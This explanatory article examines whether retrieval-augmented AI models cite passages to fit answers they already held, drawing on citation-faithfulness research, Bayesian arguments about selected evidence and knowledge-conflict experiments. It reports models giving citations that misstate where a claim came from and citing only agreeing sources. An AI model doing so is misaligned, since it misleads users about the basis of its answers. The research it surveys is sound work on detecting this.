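# Do AI models cite retrieved documents to support what they already believe?

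## What a citation in an AI answer claims

Many AI systems answer a question by searching for documents and writing a reply that cites passages from them. The citations let a reader check the reply, and they also suggest that the system found its answer in those passages. But the model may already have had an answer from its training before the search began. Researchers call it post-rationalization when a model settles on an answer first and then cites a passage that appears to fit.

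In *Cited but Unused* (2026), Abbas, Zia and Windridge asked the openly available model Qwen2.5-7B when the Seljuk Empire began and ended. The passages in its prompt contained the date 1037, and the model gave that as the start. A reader could not have known whether the date came from the passages or from the model's training. The researchers then replaced 1037 with 1866 throughout the passages and asked again. The model still replied that the empire began in 1037, when Tughril Beg founded it, and cited two of the passages. Nothing in this reply shows where 1037 came from, but the passages no longer contained it, so it came from the model's training, and the cited text contradicted it.

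### Memory, documents and the RAG pipeline

A model's parametric memory is what it can state from the numerical weights adjusted in training, without a document. Its prior on a question is the answer it would give before seeing any document, together with how strongly it favours that answer. Anyone with access to the model's output probabilities can measure that strength directly, for instance as the probability of "1037" when the prompt contains only the question.

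A model's answer may come from the retrieved documents even when the model already had a belief about the answer. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the relevant value without any documents in 220 of 425 cases. When given passages edited to contain a false value, it reported the false value in 191 of those 220 cases.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies a model with documents when it answers a question. The process starts with a search query, which may be the user's own question or one that the model writes, as in the workflow that the model developer Cohere describes in *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG)*. A search engine retrieves candidate passages, and a ranking step keeps the best few. These passages and the question make up the context, the text the model receives as input. The model then writes its reply, and citation markers link parts of the reply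 to passages.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) used a typical set-up in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. They cut Wikipedia into passages of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and retrieved 30 passages per question with BM25, a formula that scores passages by the words they share with the query. A separate model re-ranked the 30, and the top five went to Cohere's Command R+. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) also supplied five passages in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. Their prompt told the model to use only those passages, end every sentence with exactly one citation and reply "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient. Even with such an instruction, a model can still draw on its parametric memory.

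### Three ways of attaching citations

How much a reader can infer about the origin of a claim depends partly on when and how the system adds its citations.

In the simplest design, generate-then-retrieve, the model answers without documents, and the system then searches for passages that agree with the answer. Every claim therefore comes from parametric memory, and the citations are added afterward. Gemini's "double-check" button likewise searched for sources after the reply was complete. In its 2024 help page, Google warned that a link the button found was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response". Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* uses looser wording, covering links to content "related to parts of Gemini's response".

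In a second design, the model reads documents and writes its answer, and a separate step then matches sources to it. The documents may have shaped the answer, but a step that only compares texts can't show whether they did. In the version Wallat and colleagues describe, the citations come from a fresh search, so the cited passage may never have been in the context. Cohere's default mode also adds citations only after the whole reply is finished. *RAG Citations* calls this mode "accurate" because it positions the markers more precisely against segments of the final text.

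Wallat and colleagues call the citations in both designs unfaithful by design. That seems slightly too strong for the second design, since a separate matching step can find the passage that did supply the claim. But matching can't distinguish that passage from others that say the same thing, or show whether the claim came from the model's memory instead. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes late-stage methods in which a system writes an uncited answer and then traces its sources through the model's hidden states or attention patterns, the internal signals of its computation. Unlike text matching, such a trace can be evidence of where a claim came from.

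In the third design, the model writes the answer and citations together. Anthropic's Claude works this way. The model outputs citations in a standard format, which Anthropic's software turns into quoted text and document locations. Anthropic guarantees in *Citations* that they contain "valid pointers to the provided documents", so the cited text exists where the marker points. When it introduced the feature, Anthropic went further and described citations for "any claims derived from the source material". Cohere similarly describes its "fast" mode as inserting a citation when the model uses a piece of external context. Both descriptions imply that the claim came from the cited source, but writing the marker alongside the claim does not guarantee that it did.

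Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, told Llama-3.1-8B to cite only information it had taken from the document, but it still sometimes cited irrelevant documents. In a test by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B attached a citation to all 35 of the claims that the test traced to memory and to 373 of the 390 that it traced to the passages. With rates that close, a reader can learn almost nothing from a citation about whether the claim came from memory or from the passages. Two much smaller models in the same study cited far less often, wherever the claim came from.

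Wallat and colleagues therefore rank the designs by risk, with generate-then-retrieve the most prone to post-rationalization and joint writing the least. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, instead recommend drafting first and adding citations afterwards for high-stakes uses such as healthcare and law. They base this on citation correctness and on coverage, the share of the reference sources that a reply cites. On ALCE, a benchmark of questions that call for cited answers, their most advanced late-citation method reached 75% coverage, against 37% for its joint-writing counterpart. The trade-off was clearer on the fact-checking benchmark FEVER, where joint writing scored 94% on correctness with 27% coverage, and late citation scored 75% with 74% coverage. The two recommendations can both be right, because these scores don't measure whether an answer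 came from the sources or from the model's memory. A developer who follows Saxena and colleagues gives readers more sources to open but less reason to think that the answer came from them.

### Support and origin

Abbas and colleagues hold that a citation makes two claims, that the passage supports the statement and that the passage produced it. Khan and Bhuyan call the citation marker "a promise about provenance". The first claim can be true while the second is false, with no visible error. In an example from van Dort and Heuss, a medical system asked about drug interactions answers from its training data and then cites a document that happens to confirm the answer, so the citation is correct but misstates how the answer arose.

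One could object that a citation only has to support a statement, not show where the model got it. Scholars may cite a textbook for a fact they learned years earlier, and people don't usually consider that dishonest. Google's wording about related content fits this view, but Anthropic's and Cohere's descriptions do not. This standard also works better for users who check the passage, because if they find the statement there, they have a source for it wherever the model got it. Users who don't open the passage are relying on the impression that the system read it for them.

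Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, gave the second property a definition, which they refined the following year. A citation links a statement in the reply to a document. It is faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The document is among those the system retrieved and placed in the context.
2. The document supports the claim that underlies the statement.
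3. The document had a causal effect on that claim.

Citation correctness requires only the second condition, and automatic citation scores usually test for it. The refined version refers to an underlying claim because the marked words are often too short to check on their own. In a reply about penguins, for example, the citation marker may be attached to the single word "tallest", while the underlying claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world.

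In the paper's worked example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany and answers Berlin, citing two documents. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and document 2 is about Berlin's night-life. The citation to document 1 is correct whether the model took the answer from it or already had the answer from memory and cited the document because it agreed. The text on the screen is identical in both cases, but only in the first is the citation right for the right reason. The citation to document 2 is wrong, and post-rationalization can explain that too, if the model already had its answer and matched the word "Berlin". The paper also describes a document that influences the reply but does not contain the claim, such as one recording that Bonn is no longer the capital.

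| | The document influenced the claim | The document did not influence the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **It supports the claim** | Faithful: document 1, used and cited | Correct but unfaithful: document 1, cited to fit an answer from memory |
| **It does not support the claim** | Related context: the document about Bonn | Wrong citation: the document about night-life |

Wallat and colleagues count both cells in the right-hand column as possible post-rationalization, whereas Abbas and colleagues use the term only for citations that are correct but not faithful. The two groups' rates therefore do not measure quite the same thing.

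Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) made the same distinction earlier, in different terms, in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. They call an attribution corroborative if the source supports the output, whether by an exact match, a valid paraphrase or logical entailment. This does not depend on the model, so the same sources would corroborate the same sentence if a different model produced it. An attribution is contributive if the source affected this particular model's output, which is tested counterfactually.

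Worledge and colleagues first define contribution for training data. A source contributed to a claim if the model would no longer make that claim after being retrained without the source. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. A source contributed if removing it would change the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometres", but not if the answer would become "3,475,000 metres", which is the same claim in other units. For documents in the context, they propose the simpler counterfactual of what the model would have written without the document.

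That test shows that the third condition for a faithful citation is ambiguous. If document 1 is removed from the Berlin example, almost any model will still answer Berlin. By the counterfactual test the document contributed nothing, even if the model copied the answer from it. "Causal effect" can mean that information flowed from the document into the claim, or that the claim depended on the document. These meanings give different results exactly when the document agrees with what the model already remembers. Abbas and colleagues avoided the problem by editing the passages to contradict the model's memory.

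Wallat and colleagues suggest that when a system makes a claim it did not take from any document, it should leave the citation out or name "model memory" as the source. Either choice would lower its score on metrics that reward a system for citing as many of its statements as possible.

### Three separate faults

Complaints that a model "ignored the evidence" or "cited what it already believed" can refer to three different things.

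The first is failing to update on a document, where the answer follows the model's memory even though the document contradicts it. Whether this is a fault depends on the document. Qwen2.5-7B was right to keep 1037 for the Seljuk Empire, since the document's date, 1866, was false. When Abbas and colleagues edited passages about the first iPhone, the same model followed them and gave the release date as June 29, 1967, an absurd answer with faithful citations. The larger Qwen2.5-14B sometimes did better. When passages were edited to place the last season of the TV series *Jersey Shore* in 2029, it gave and cited that date but added that the sources might contain an error.

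An AI answer can mislead readers by citing only the documents that agree with it. Suppose a search on two drugs returns three passages reporting an interaction and two reporting none, and the answer denies any interaction and cites only those two. Both citations are correct, and they may also be faithful if the model relied on those passages, but the reader is misled because the answer omits the other three. A search agent, a model that writes its own queries and chooses which results to open, can mislead readers in the same way by never looking for contrary evidence.

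A model can misreport where a claim came from even when its answer is true and its choice of sources is fair, as when it recalls that Berlin is the capital and cites document 1. This is the hardest of these faults to detect because comparing texts can't reveal it. A reader can catch a failure to update by comparing the reply with the cited passage, and selective citation by looking at the search results that the reply left out. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that detecting a false account of origin requires examining the model's internal computation. Abbas and colleagues, like Khan and Bhuyan, instead change the documents and record whether the answer or the citation changes.

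## How much a supporting passage should count when the answer came first

To say that a model gave a document too little weight, one needs a standard for how much weight it deserved. Bayes' rule is the usual one. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) states it in terms of the odds between two competing propositions:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds of B against A are the probability of B divided by the probability of A before the evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if B is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if A is true. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

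### When a model should keep its first answer

Suppose a model favours answer A over B, the only alternative, and its search returns a document asserting B. If such a document would assert B 90% of the time when B is true and 5% of the time when A is true, the likelihood ratio is 18 in favour of B. A model that initially gave A a probability of 80% starts with odds of 1 to 4 for B. Multiplying by 18 gives 4.5 to 1, or about 82% for B, so the model should change its answer. A model that initially gave A 99% starts at 1 to 99 and ends at 18 to 99, or about 15% for B, so it should keep A.

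A model that keeps its original answer is therefore not necessarily at fault. The second model should still have raised its doubt about A from 1% to 15%, and a reply that flatly states A hides this change. If an experiment records only the final answer, researchers can't tell whether the model ignored the document or weighed it and kept A. Bayes' rule also takes the starting 99% as given, but that figure is justified only if the model is right about 99 times in 100 when it is this sure. An overconfident model can apply the rule perfectly and still keep its wrong answers.

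### What selection does to a supporting passage

When a model post-rationalizes, the passage it cites usually agrees with its answer, so the question is how much that agreement should raise a reader's confidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a search returns ten passages, and each independently supports the model's answer with probability 0.5 if the answer is true and 0.1 if it is false.

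If a reader draws one passage at random and it supports the answer, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.1, or 5. A model that already has its answer can search all ten passages for one to cite, and it succeeds if at least one agrees. The probability of that is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%, if the answer is true, and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.5, because the model would find a supporting passage for most false answers too.

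A reader who thought the answer 70% likely before seeing the citation, and who assumes the passage was picked at random, will raise that estimate to 92%. If the model chose the passage from ten because it supported the answer, only 78% is warranted. The gap widens as the search returns more passages, because the likelihood ratio falls from about 2.4 with five passages to 1.5 with ten and 1.1 with twenty. With a hundred, a model can find support for nearly any answer, so the citation is almost no evidence that the answer is right.

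Showing all ten passages restores the lost information, because the reader can then count. From the same 70% prior, the count leads to very different conclusions:

| Passages that support the answer | Likelihood ratio | Warranted confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.025 | 6% |
| 2 of 10 | 0.23 | 35% |
| 3 of 10 | 2.0 | 83% |
| 4 of 10 | 18 | 98% |
| 5 of 10 | 165 | 99.7% |

An answer that cites one agreeing passage looks the same in every row. The 78% is the average over all cases with at least one agreeing passage, weighted by how likely each case is.

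Independence here means that, given whether the answer is true, knowing that one passage supports it doesn't change the probability that another does. Web pages often violate this assumption because they copy each other. If all ten passages repeated one press release, they would agree or disagree together, and "at least one agrees" would again have a ratio of 5. Choosing one copy to cite therefore doesn't weaken the evidence, but counting each copy separately overstates it. Ten agreeing copies have a combined ratio of 5, whereas ten agreeing independent passages would have a ratio of 5¹⁰, nearly ten million.

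None of this depends on the answer having come first. Philosophers of science have long debated whether evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if someone built the theory to fit it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) uses the name predictivism for the view that prediction gives stronger support. On that view, an answer from memory might even gain extra support when a later search confirms it. *Prediction and accommodation revisited* argues instead that whether the theory or the evidence came first makes no difference to confirmation. Neither position makes the chosen passage strong evidence, because a successful prediction supports a theory to the extent that it could have failed, and there is little risk that a model picking from ten passages will find none that agrees with its answer.

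How much a report should count as evidence depends on the rule used to choose what it includes. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, a later essay on the same example, adds that such a rule misleads only listeners who are mistaken about it. Disclosing the rule can therefore be nearly as good as removing it.

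In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern examine when a person can ignore the rule that selected a report and simply update on the fact reported. The probability of receiving that report must be the same in every possible state of the world in which it is true, and they show that this condition holds rather rarely. A blind draw meets it, since it shows passage 4 one time in ten whatever the other nine contain. A model that picks at random among the agreeing passages does not, because it always cites passage 4 if no other passage agrees but only one time in five if four others do. It is therefore most likely to cite passage 4 when few others agree.

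Readers of AI answers seldom know the selection rule. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes ways to update when the rule is partly unknown, but these still require some idea of what it might be. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) surveys research on disclosure, in which economists have emphasised sceptical inference from silence, where a receiver holds missing evidence against the sender. A reader of an AI answer can do this only with some idea of what the search returned.

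### If the passage supports the claim, does its origin matter?

In the calculation above, a supporting passage counts for less when the answer came first, but it still counts for something, because the ratio of 1.5 is well below 5 but above 1. This supports neither of two opposing views. One is that a citation need only support its statement, since a passage has the same words however the model came to cite it, and its bearing on the truth therefore can't depend on what happened inside the model. Abbas and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that a passage agreeing with a claim it did not produce is evidence "lacking confirmatory power".

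The objection succeeds when the source is authoritative and the reader can check it. If a user asks what notice period a contract requires, and the cited clause states it, the clause settles the matter even if the model guessed. Very reliable sources come close to settling it too. Suppose each of the ten passages would support a false answer only one time in a thousand instead of one in ten. A passage drawn blindly then raises the reader's confidence from 70% to 99.9%, and a chosen passage raises it to 99.6%. Selection still cuts the likelihood ratio from 500 to 100, but the difference is unlikely to change any practical decision. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) reaches a similar result for a sender who wants to persuade. The receiver learns less when they can't verify what the sender left out or how much the sender saw, but good evidence partly makes up for this.

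Taking supporting passages at face value fails when each source is weak and someone has chosen among them. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) simulated the tobacco industry's practice of circulating favourable research. Scientists in their model test a new action that works slightly more often than an established one. Policy makers, who begin sceptical of the new action, update by Bayes' rule on results from some of the scientists. A propagandist also sends them real findings by the same scientists, but only those that favour the established action. Under many settings, the scientists converged on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain that the established action was better. The policy makers did better when they heard from more scientists directly.

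Checking each citation would not have helped these policy makers, because every result was genuine. They mistakenly treated a selected sample as an ordinary one. In the model, they also count a result twice if it reaches them from both a scientist and the propagandist, which makes the effect larger. A citation system that tends to cite documents that agree with its answer filters the evidence in the same way, even though it has no propagandist's motive.

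Several citations can also rest on one source. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, criticised the idea that a novice should side with the greater number of experts, partly because opinions that are not independent add nothing to each other. Lahno, in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, shows that a majority of equally competent experts may lack authority even when they judge independently, if they all judge from the same evidence. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not always true. That seems right for a newspaper that repeats an agency report only after checking it, since the repetition then adds some information, while a page that copies the report automatically adds none.

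The model's memory can also depend on the passage it cites. If a model learned a date from Wikipedia and then cites the Wikipedia article, the two agree partly because the model learned the date from that article. A reader who is already 70% confident in the answer, based on how often the model is right, should raise that figure very little. The answer's origin matters because it determines how many separate pieces of evidence the reader has. An answer copied from a passage is as reliable as that passage, while an answer from memory is as reliable as the model's memory, plus whatever the passage adds.

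None of this justifies dismissing every citation as cherry-picked. Yudkowsky warns against using the filtering of evidence as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments, and notes that someone who already knows a subject well has less reason to suspect hidden evidence. A newcomer who sees only one side should discount a supporting passage the most.

### A prior on the context instead of a fixed rule

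A system that finds its memory and its documents in conflict has to decide which to follow, and most methods settle this in advance. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that every such rule must fail somewhere. They write the decision as Bayes' rule for the case in which the context gives one answer and the model's memory another:

log odds that the context is right and memory wrong = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio of the evidence

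The prior reflects how often each source is right when the sources conflict in a given deployment. A curated medical library and an open web search need different priors, and a single question isn't enough to determine which one applies.

In their proof against fixed rules, a correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, and π is the share of contexts whose answer is right. The average score of any rule that ignores π is a linear function of π. For example, a system that always repeats the context scores 0.8 where 90% of contexts are right and −0.5 where 25% are. A system that always answers from memory, and is right half the time, scores 0 in both cases. The best possible score for someone who knows π is a convex curve that lies on or above all these lines, so a fixed rule can match it in some deployments but scores lower wherever a different rule would be better. *In RAG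 We Trust?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which an instruction to answer only from the context left a model about six points less accurate than it was without documents.

Measuring how much a model disagrees with its context can detect a conflict, but it does not show which side is wrong. Pham Van and Tran tested AdaCAD, which pushes a model further toward the context the more its next-word probabilities change when the context is added. With Llama-3.1-8B, this push was about equally strong on wrong contexts whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). *TrustMargin* (2026) uses evidence that bears more directly on which answer to prefer. It compares how plausible the model finds the two answers with and without the passages, and takes the retrieved answer only if the combined score passes a threshold. A single threshold for all deployments still amounts to an unstated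 prior about which answer to trust.

To test the theory, Pham Van and Tran built GRACE, a set of questions with facts from the Wikidata knowledge graph as context. Each question appears with four different contexts. One has the correct facts, one lacks a needed fact, one replaces that fact with a false one, and one includes both the true and false versions. Because the question stays the same, any change in score comes from the context. They ran thirteen existing methods and scored each by the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B include a plain reader, which is given the context and may also use its own knowledge; USC, which picks the most consistent of several sampled answers; Astute RAG, which starts from the model's memory; and GenRead, which doesn't use the retrieved context.

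| Method | Correct context | False context | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 70.5 | −63.9 | 22.6 |
| USC | 71.6 | −56.9 | 29.4 |
| Astute RAG | 40.1 | −8.4 | 21.7 |
| GenRead | 1.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Pham Van and Tran's system | 64.3 | 17.9 | 45.3 |

Their own system first prompts the model six times to write notes, from its own knowledge, about the question and the supplied facts. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true, partly from how many of the six runs produced it. The model then reports the information in the context separately from its own knowledge. A classifier gives each candidate answer a probability, and the system selects the most probable one only if its probability exceeds 50%.

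The system applies the prior at this last step. The developers trained the classifier on data in which a quarter of the contexts were correct. A user who expects a different share enters it as π, and the system adds logit π − logit 0.25 to the log odds of every answer taken from the context, where logit p = log(p/(1 − p)). An answer rated at 50% under the original setting rises to 90% if the user enters three-quarters.

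With π set to the true share of correct contexts, the system scored higher than the best existing method at every mixture, by up to 26 points. The lead was statistically clear up to a share of 75% correct contexts for Qwen and 50% for Llama. It almost disappeared when nearly all contexts were correct, because following the context is then already the best policy. Removing the model's notes lowered the score by 21.7 points with Qwen and 14.4 with Llama, so much of the gain comes simply from having the model state what it knows.

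Keeping the two sources apart also gives users information that an ordinary citation leaves out. When asked who wrote *The Double Helix* and given a context that named Vladimir Lenin, the plain reader answered "Vladimir Lenin". The new system also reported the context's answer, but added that James Watson was the actual author. On false contexts, the share of Qwen's replies that were wrong and carried no warning of a conflict fell from 69% to 11%. However, the system also gave a warning on 13% of the questions whose context was correct.

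The results were weaker outside GRACE. Pham Van and Tran fixed the system and their hypotheses before testing it on ClashEval, where 89% of 10,942 records contain an altered document. With Llama, it beat two control methods, CK-PLUG and TCR, by 12 and 26 points, but GenRead did better than all three by ignoring the documents and abstaining on 62% of questions. The classifier was badly calibrated on ordinary prose, giving an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time. On questions about housing law, where Qwen's answers from memory were wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0 and the plain reader scored 11.4. Raising π to 0.99 raised the system's score to 8.8.

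The theory also requires the user to supply π. The researchers knew its true value on GRACE because they had built the mixture. A developer would have to estimate it, for instance by checking a sample of retrieved passages against trusted answers, and re-estimate it whenever the search engine or the subject changed. A rough estimate may be enough in some settings, since the overall GRACE score moved by less than two points for any π between 0.1 and 0.5.

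## How models weigh a document against what they remember

A model that simply receives documents in its prompt has no setting for π. How much it relies on them depends on its training, the wording of the prompt and the documents themselves. Researchers mostly study this by creating a context-memory conflict, in which a passage contradicts the answer the model gives without it, and recording which of the two answers the model gives when it has the passage.

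### One contradicting document

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021), Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues used entity substitution to create conflicts between a passage and what a model had learned in training. They replaced the answer in the passage with another name of the same type, much as Abbas and colleagues later replaced the date in passages about the Seljuk Empire. The models often still gave the answer they had learned in training, and this became the accepted view of how language models treat contrary evidence.

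Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, instead attributed models' tendency to keep their remembered answers to the passages used to test them. Swapping a name in a passage leaves other details that still fit the original name. When an edited sentence presented London as the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument, ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C. They therefore had ChatGPT write new passages from scratch in support of a false answer. One described Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and placed a royal palace there. Models usually gave the answer such passages supported. With two documents contradicting the remembered answer and none supporting it, GPT-4 kept that answer 9% of the time and ChatGPT 4%.

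A model can reasonably discount a garbled passage, because garbled text is weak evidence. It also has some reason to rely on a fluent passage if most of the text it encounters is honest.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied how far the document departed from the truth. They tested six models on 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg, although the reference answer was 30 mg. It answered 30 mg when given the unaltered document and 45 mg when an altered version gave that figure, but still answered 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

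When only the remembered answer was right, GPT-4o followed the false document 61% of the time, and Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. When only the document was right, the six models followed it in 79% to 90% of cases. A model was also more likely to adopt the document's answer if it had assigned a low probability to its own. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, under which a weak prior should change more easily, but it doesn't show whether models update by the right amount. *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) measures the strength of a memory without output probabilities, by rephrasing the question several times and checking whether the answers agree.

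### What still holds in 2026

Developers have since replaced the models in these studies, but newer work confirms that models are more likely to follow coherent text. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters. They first gave the models a bare false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London," and then asked for Poland's capital. When they replaced the statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models followed the context more often. The median increase was 19 percentage points, with a range of 1 to 57.

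The effect of a weak prior also persists. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked six models about news events, first without a passage, to record what each model knew, and then with one passage that asserted a false answer. Their standard prompt let the model use both its memory and the passage, and asked for the answer it believed. A second prompt told the model to check the passage but base its answer mainly on it. The table shows how often five of the models adopted the false answer. The earlier events happened before the models' training cut-offs, and the later events happened after them.

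| Model | Earlier events, standard prompt | Earlier events, checking prompt | Later events, standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% |

Under the standard prompt, every model adopted more false answers about later events, which it could rarely know about, than about earlier ones. Some models still often adopted the false answer when they knew the correct one. Among questions about earlier events, DeepSeek-V3 adopted the false answer on 92% of those it could not answer unaided, and its totals imply a rate of about 63% on those it could.

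The checking prompt made every model more likely to accept false passages about the earlier events. Asked whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020, o4-mini rejected a false passage naming Julian Castro under the standard prompt but accepted it when told to check. The instruction to prioritize the passage can cause this by itself. When Lai and Huang gave that instruction without asking for a check on 902 of the later questions, all five models adopted the passage's answer more often. A different prompt warned of misleading passages and gave the model's own knowledge priority. On the earlier events, it restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers lost under the checking prompt, and accuracy with true passages stayed within one point of the standard prompt.

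Even wording that gives no instruction can change whether a model follows the document or its memory. In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital when the prompt used a question-and-answer format, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of [country] is". Placing an irrelevant paragraph on plant cells between the false statement about the capital and the question raised the share of answers that followed the context from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by 39 percentage points in one of the Ministral models.

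The phrasing of the claim matters too. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) stated false alternatives to 3,462 facts in 19 ways each. They analysed 16 models, counting only facts that the model knew. Models gave more credence to a claim attributed to a reference work than to one that "my brother believes" or that "might" be true, as a sensible reader would. But commands to remember the claim and wording suited to a small child were also among the most persuasive forms. The claims came from the user, not from retrieved documents, so a model may have treated some of them as requests to pretend the claim was true.

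Larger models more often kept the remembered answer, both in Fouilhé and colleagues' tests and in the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families that Du and colleagues examined. Part of the trend in Fouilhé and colleagues' tests arises because small models remember less. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, has no consistent effect on reliance on memory. It raised that reliance by 21 points in Ministral and lowered it by 13 in Qwen3.

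Coherent passages therefore still persuade models, especially when the model's prior belief is weak. The older idea that a given model inherently favors either its memory or the document is less well supported, because the same model can do either depending on the prompt.

### Documents on both sides

A search often returns some documents that agree with the model's memory and some that do not. Only then can a model pick the agreeing ones and pass over the rest, so this case comes closest to selective support. Xie and colleagues built it step by step:

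1. They asked a model a question without documents and had it write a background passage to support its answer.
2. They chose a contradicting answer, and ChatGPT wrote a passage in support of it.
3. An entailment model, which judges whether one text supports another, confirmed that each passage backed its answer.
4. They gave the model its own passage as the only evidence and dropped the question if its answer changed. This removed weakly held memories.

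The model then saw a mixture of documents in random order and chose between the remembered answer, the contradicting answer and "uncertain". For mixtures with more documents, Xie and colleagues added human-written texts such as Wikipedia passages and generated further ones to balance the two sides. They scored the choices with the memorization ratio, which Longpre and colleagues had used before them:

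memorization ratio = f_m / (f_m + f_c)

f_m is how often the model chose the remembered answer, and f_c is how often it chose the contradicting one. The ratio excludes "uncertain" replies, and 50% means the model chose both answers equally often. The table gives the ratios as percentages for PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works. Each column heading gives the number of documents that agreed with the model's memory, then the number that contradicted it.

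| Model | 0 v 2 | 1 v 2 | 1 v 1 | 2 v 2 | 2 v 1 | 2 v 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7 | 30.0 | 43.0 | 63.3 | 86.2 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.0 | 99.8 |
| PaLM2 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 56.8 | 53.9 | 69.9 | 89.5 |
| Qwen-7B | 2.3 | 32.5 | 52.3 | 63.0 | 80.4 | 99.2 |
| Llama2-7B | 2.6 | 34.6 | 58.4 | 65.1 | 83.7 | 91.7 |
| Llama2-70B | 3.0 | 21.6 | 58.4 | 62.9 | 72.9 | 96.0 |
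| Vicuna-7B | 1.7 | 29.5 | 45.9 | 56.2 | 74.6 | 98.6 |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6 | 49.5 | 51.7 | 75.7 | 87.7 | 99.1 |

Models mostly followed the majority of documents, but one document that agreed with the model's own answer had a large effect even when outnumbered. GPT-4 kept its answer 9% of the time against two contradicting documents, and 50% of the time when one document that agreed with it was added. The rate rose from 4% to 30% for ChatGPT and did not change for PaLM2.

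If a model ignored its own memory and gave both sides equal weight, its ratios in the 1 v 2 and 2 v 1 columns would add up to 100. The sums were 141 for GPT-4, 137 for Vicuna-33B and 116 for ChatGPT, but 94 for Llama2-70B and 86 for PaLM2. Six of the eight models had sums above 100, which indicates a lean toward memory, though Vicuna-7B's lean was slight.

Xie and colleagues call this a strong confirmation bias. They also point out that the ratio usually rose when they doubled the documents on both sides, from 43% to 63% for ChatGPT. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the larger mixtures could include Wikipedia passages that supported the true answer, so a remembered answer that was correct may have gained a better document. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps to answer, doubling the documents made almost no difference to ChatGPT, GPT-4 or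 Llama2-7B.

In *CONFLICTBANK*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with twelve models and a far larger set of questions. With only contradicting evidence, every model's memorization ratio was below 50%. With one document on each side, they report ratios above 50% for every model. Larger models in the same family abandoned their remembered answers more often, the opposite of what Fouilhé and colleagues found with a single contradiction. Some of the contradictions were mild enough that a model could accept them without giving up what it remembers. One type dated a new fact in the future, such as Elon Musk running Google in 2035, and another described a different person with the same name.

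Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested models in conditions closer to an ordinary search. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) had already paired contentious questions with web paragraphs for and against. Naphade collected about nine paragraphs for each of 1,635 yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. With all the paragraphs for a question in the context, four models agreed with the majority of the paragraphs in 68% to 73% of cases. The models changed their original answer, given without the paragraphs, on only 10% to 22% of the questions.

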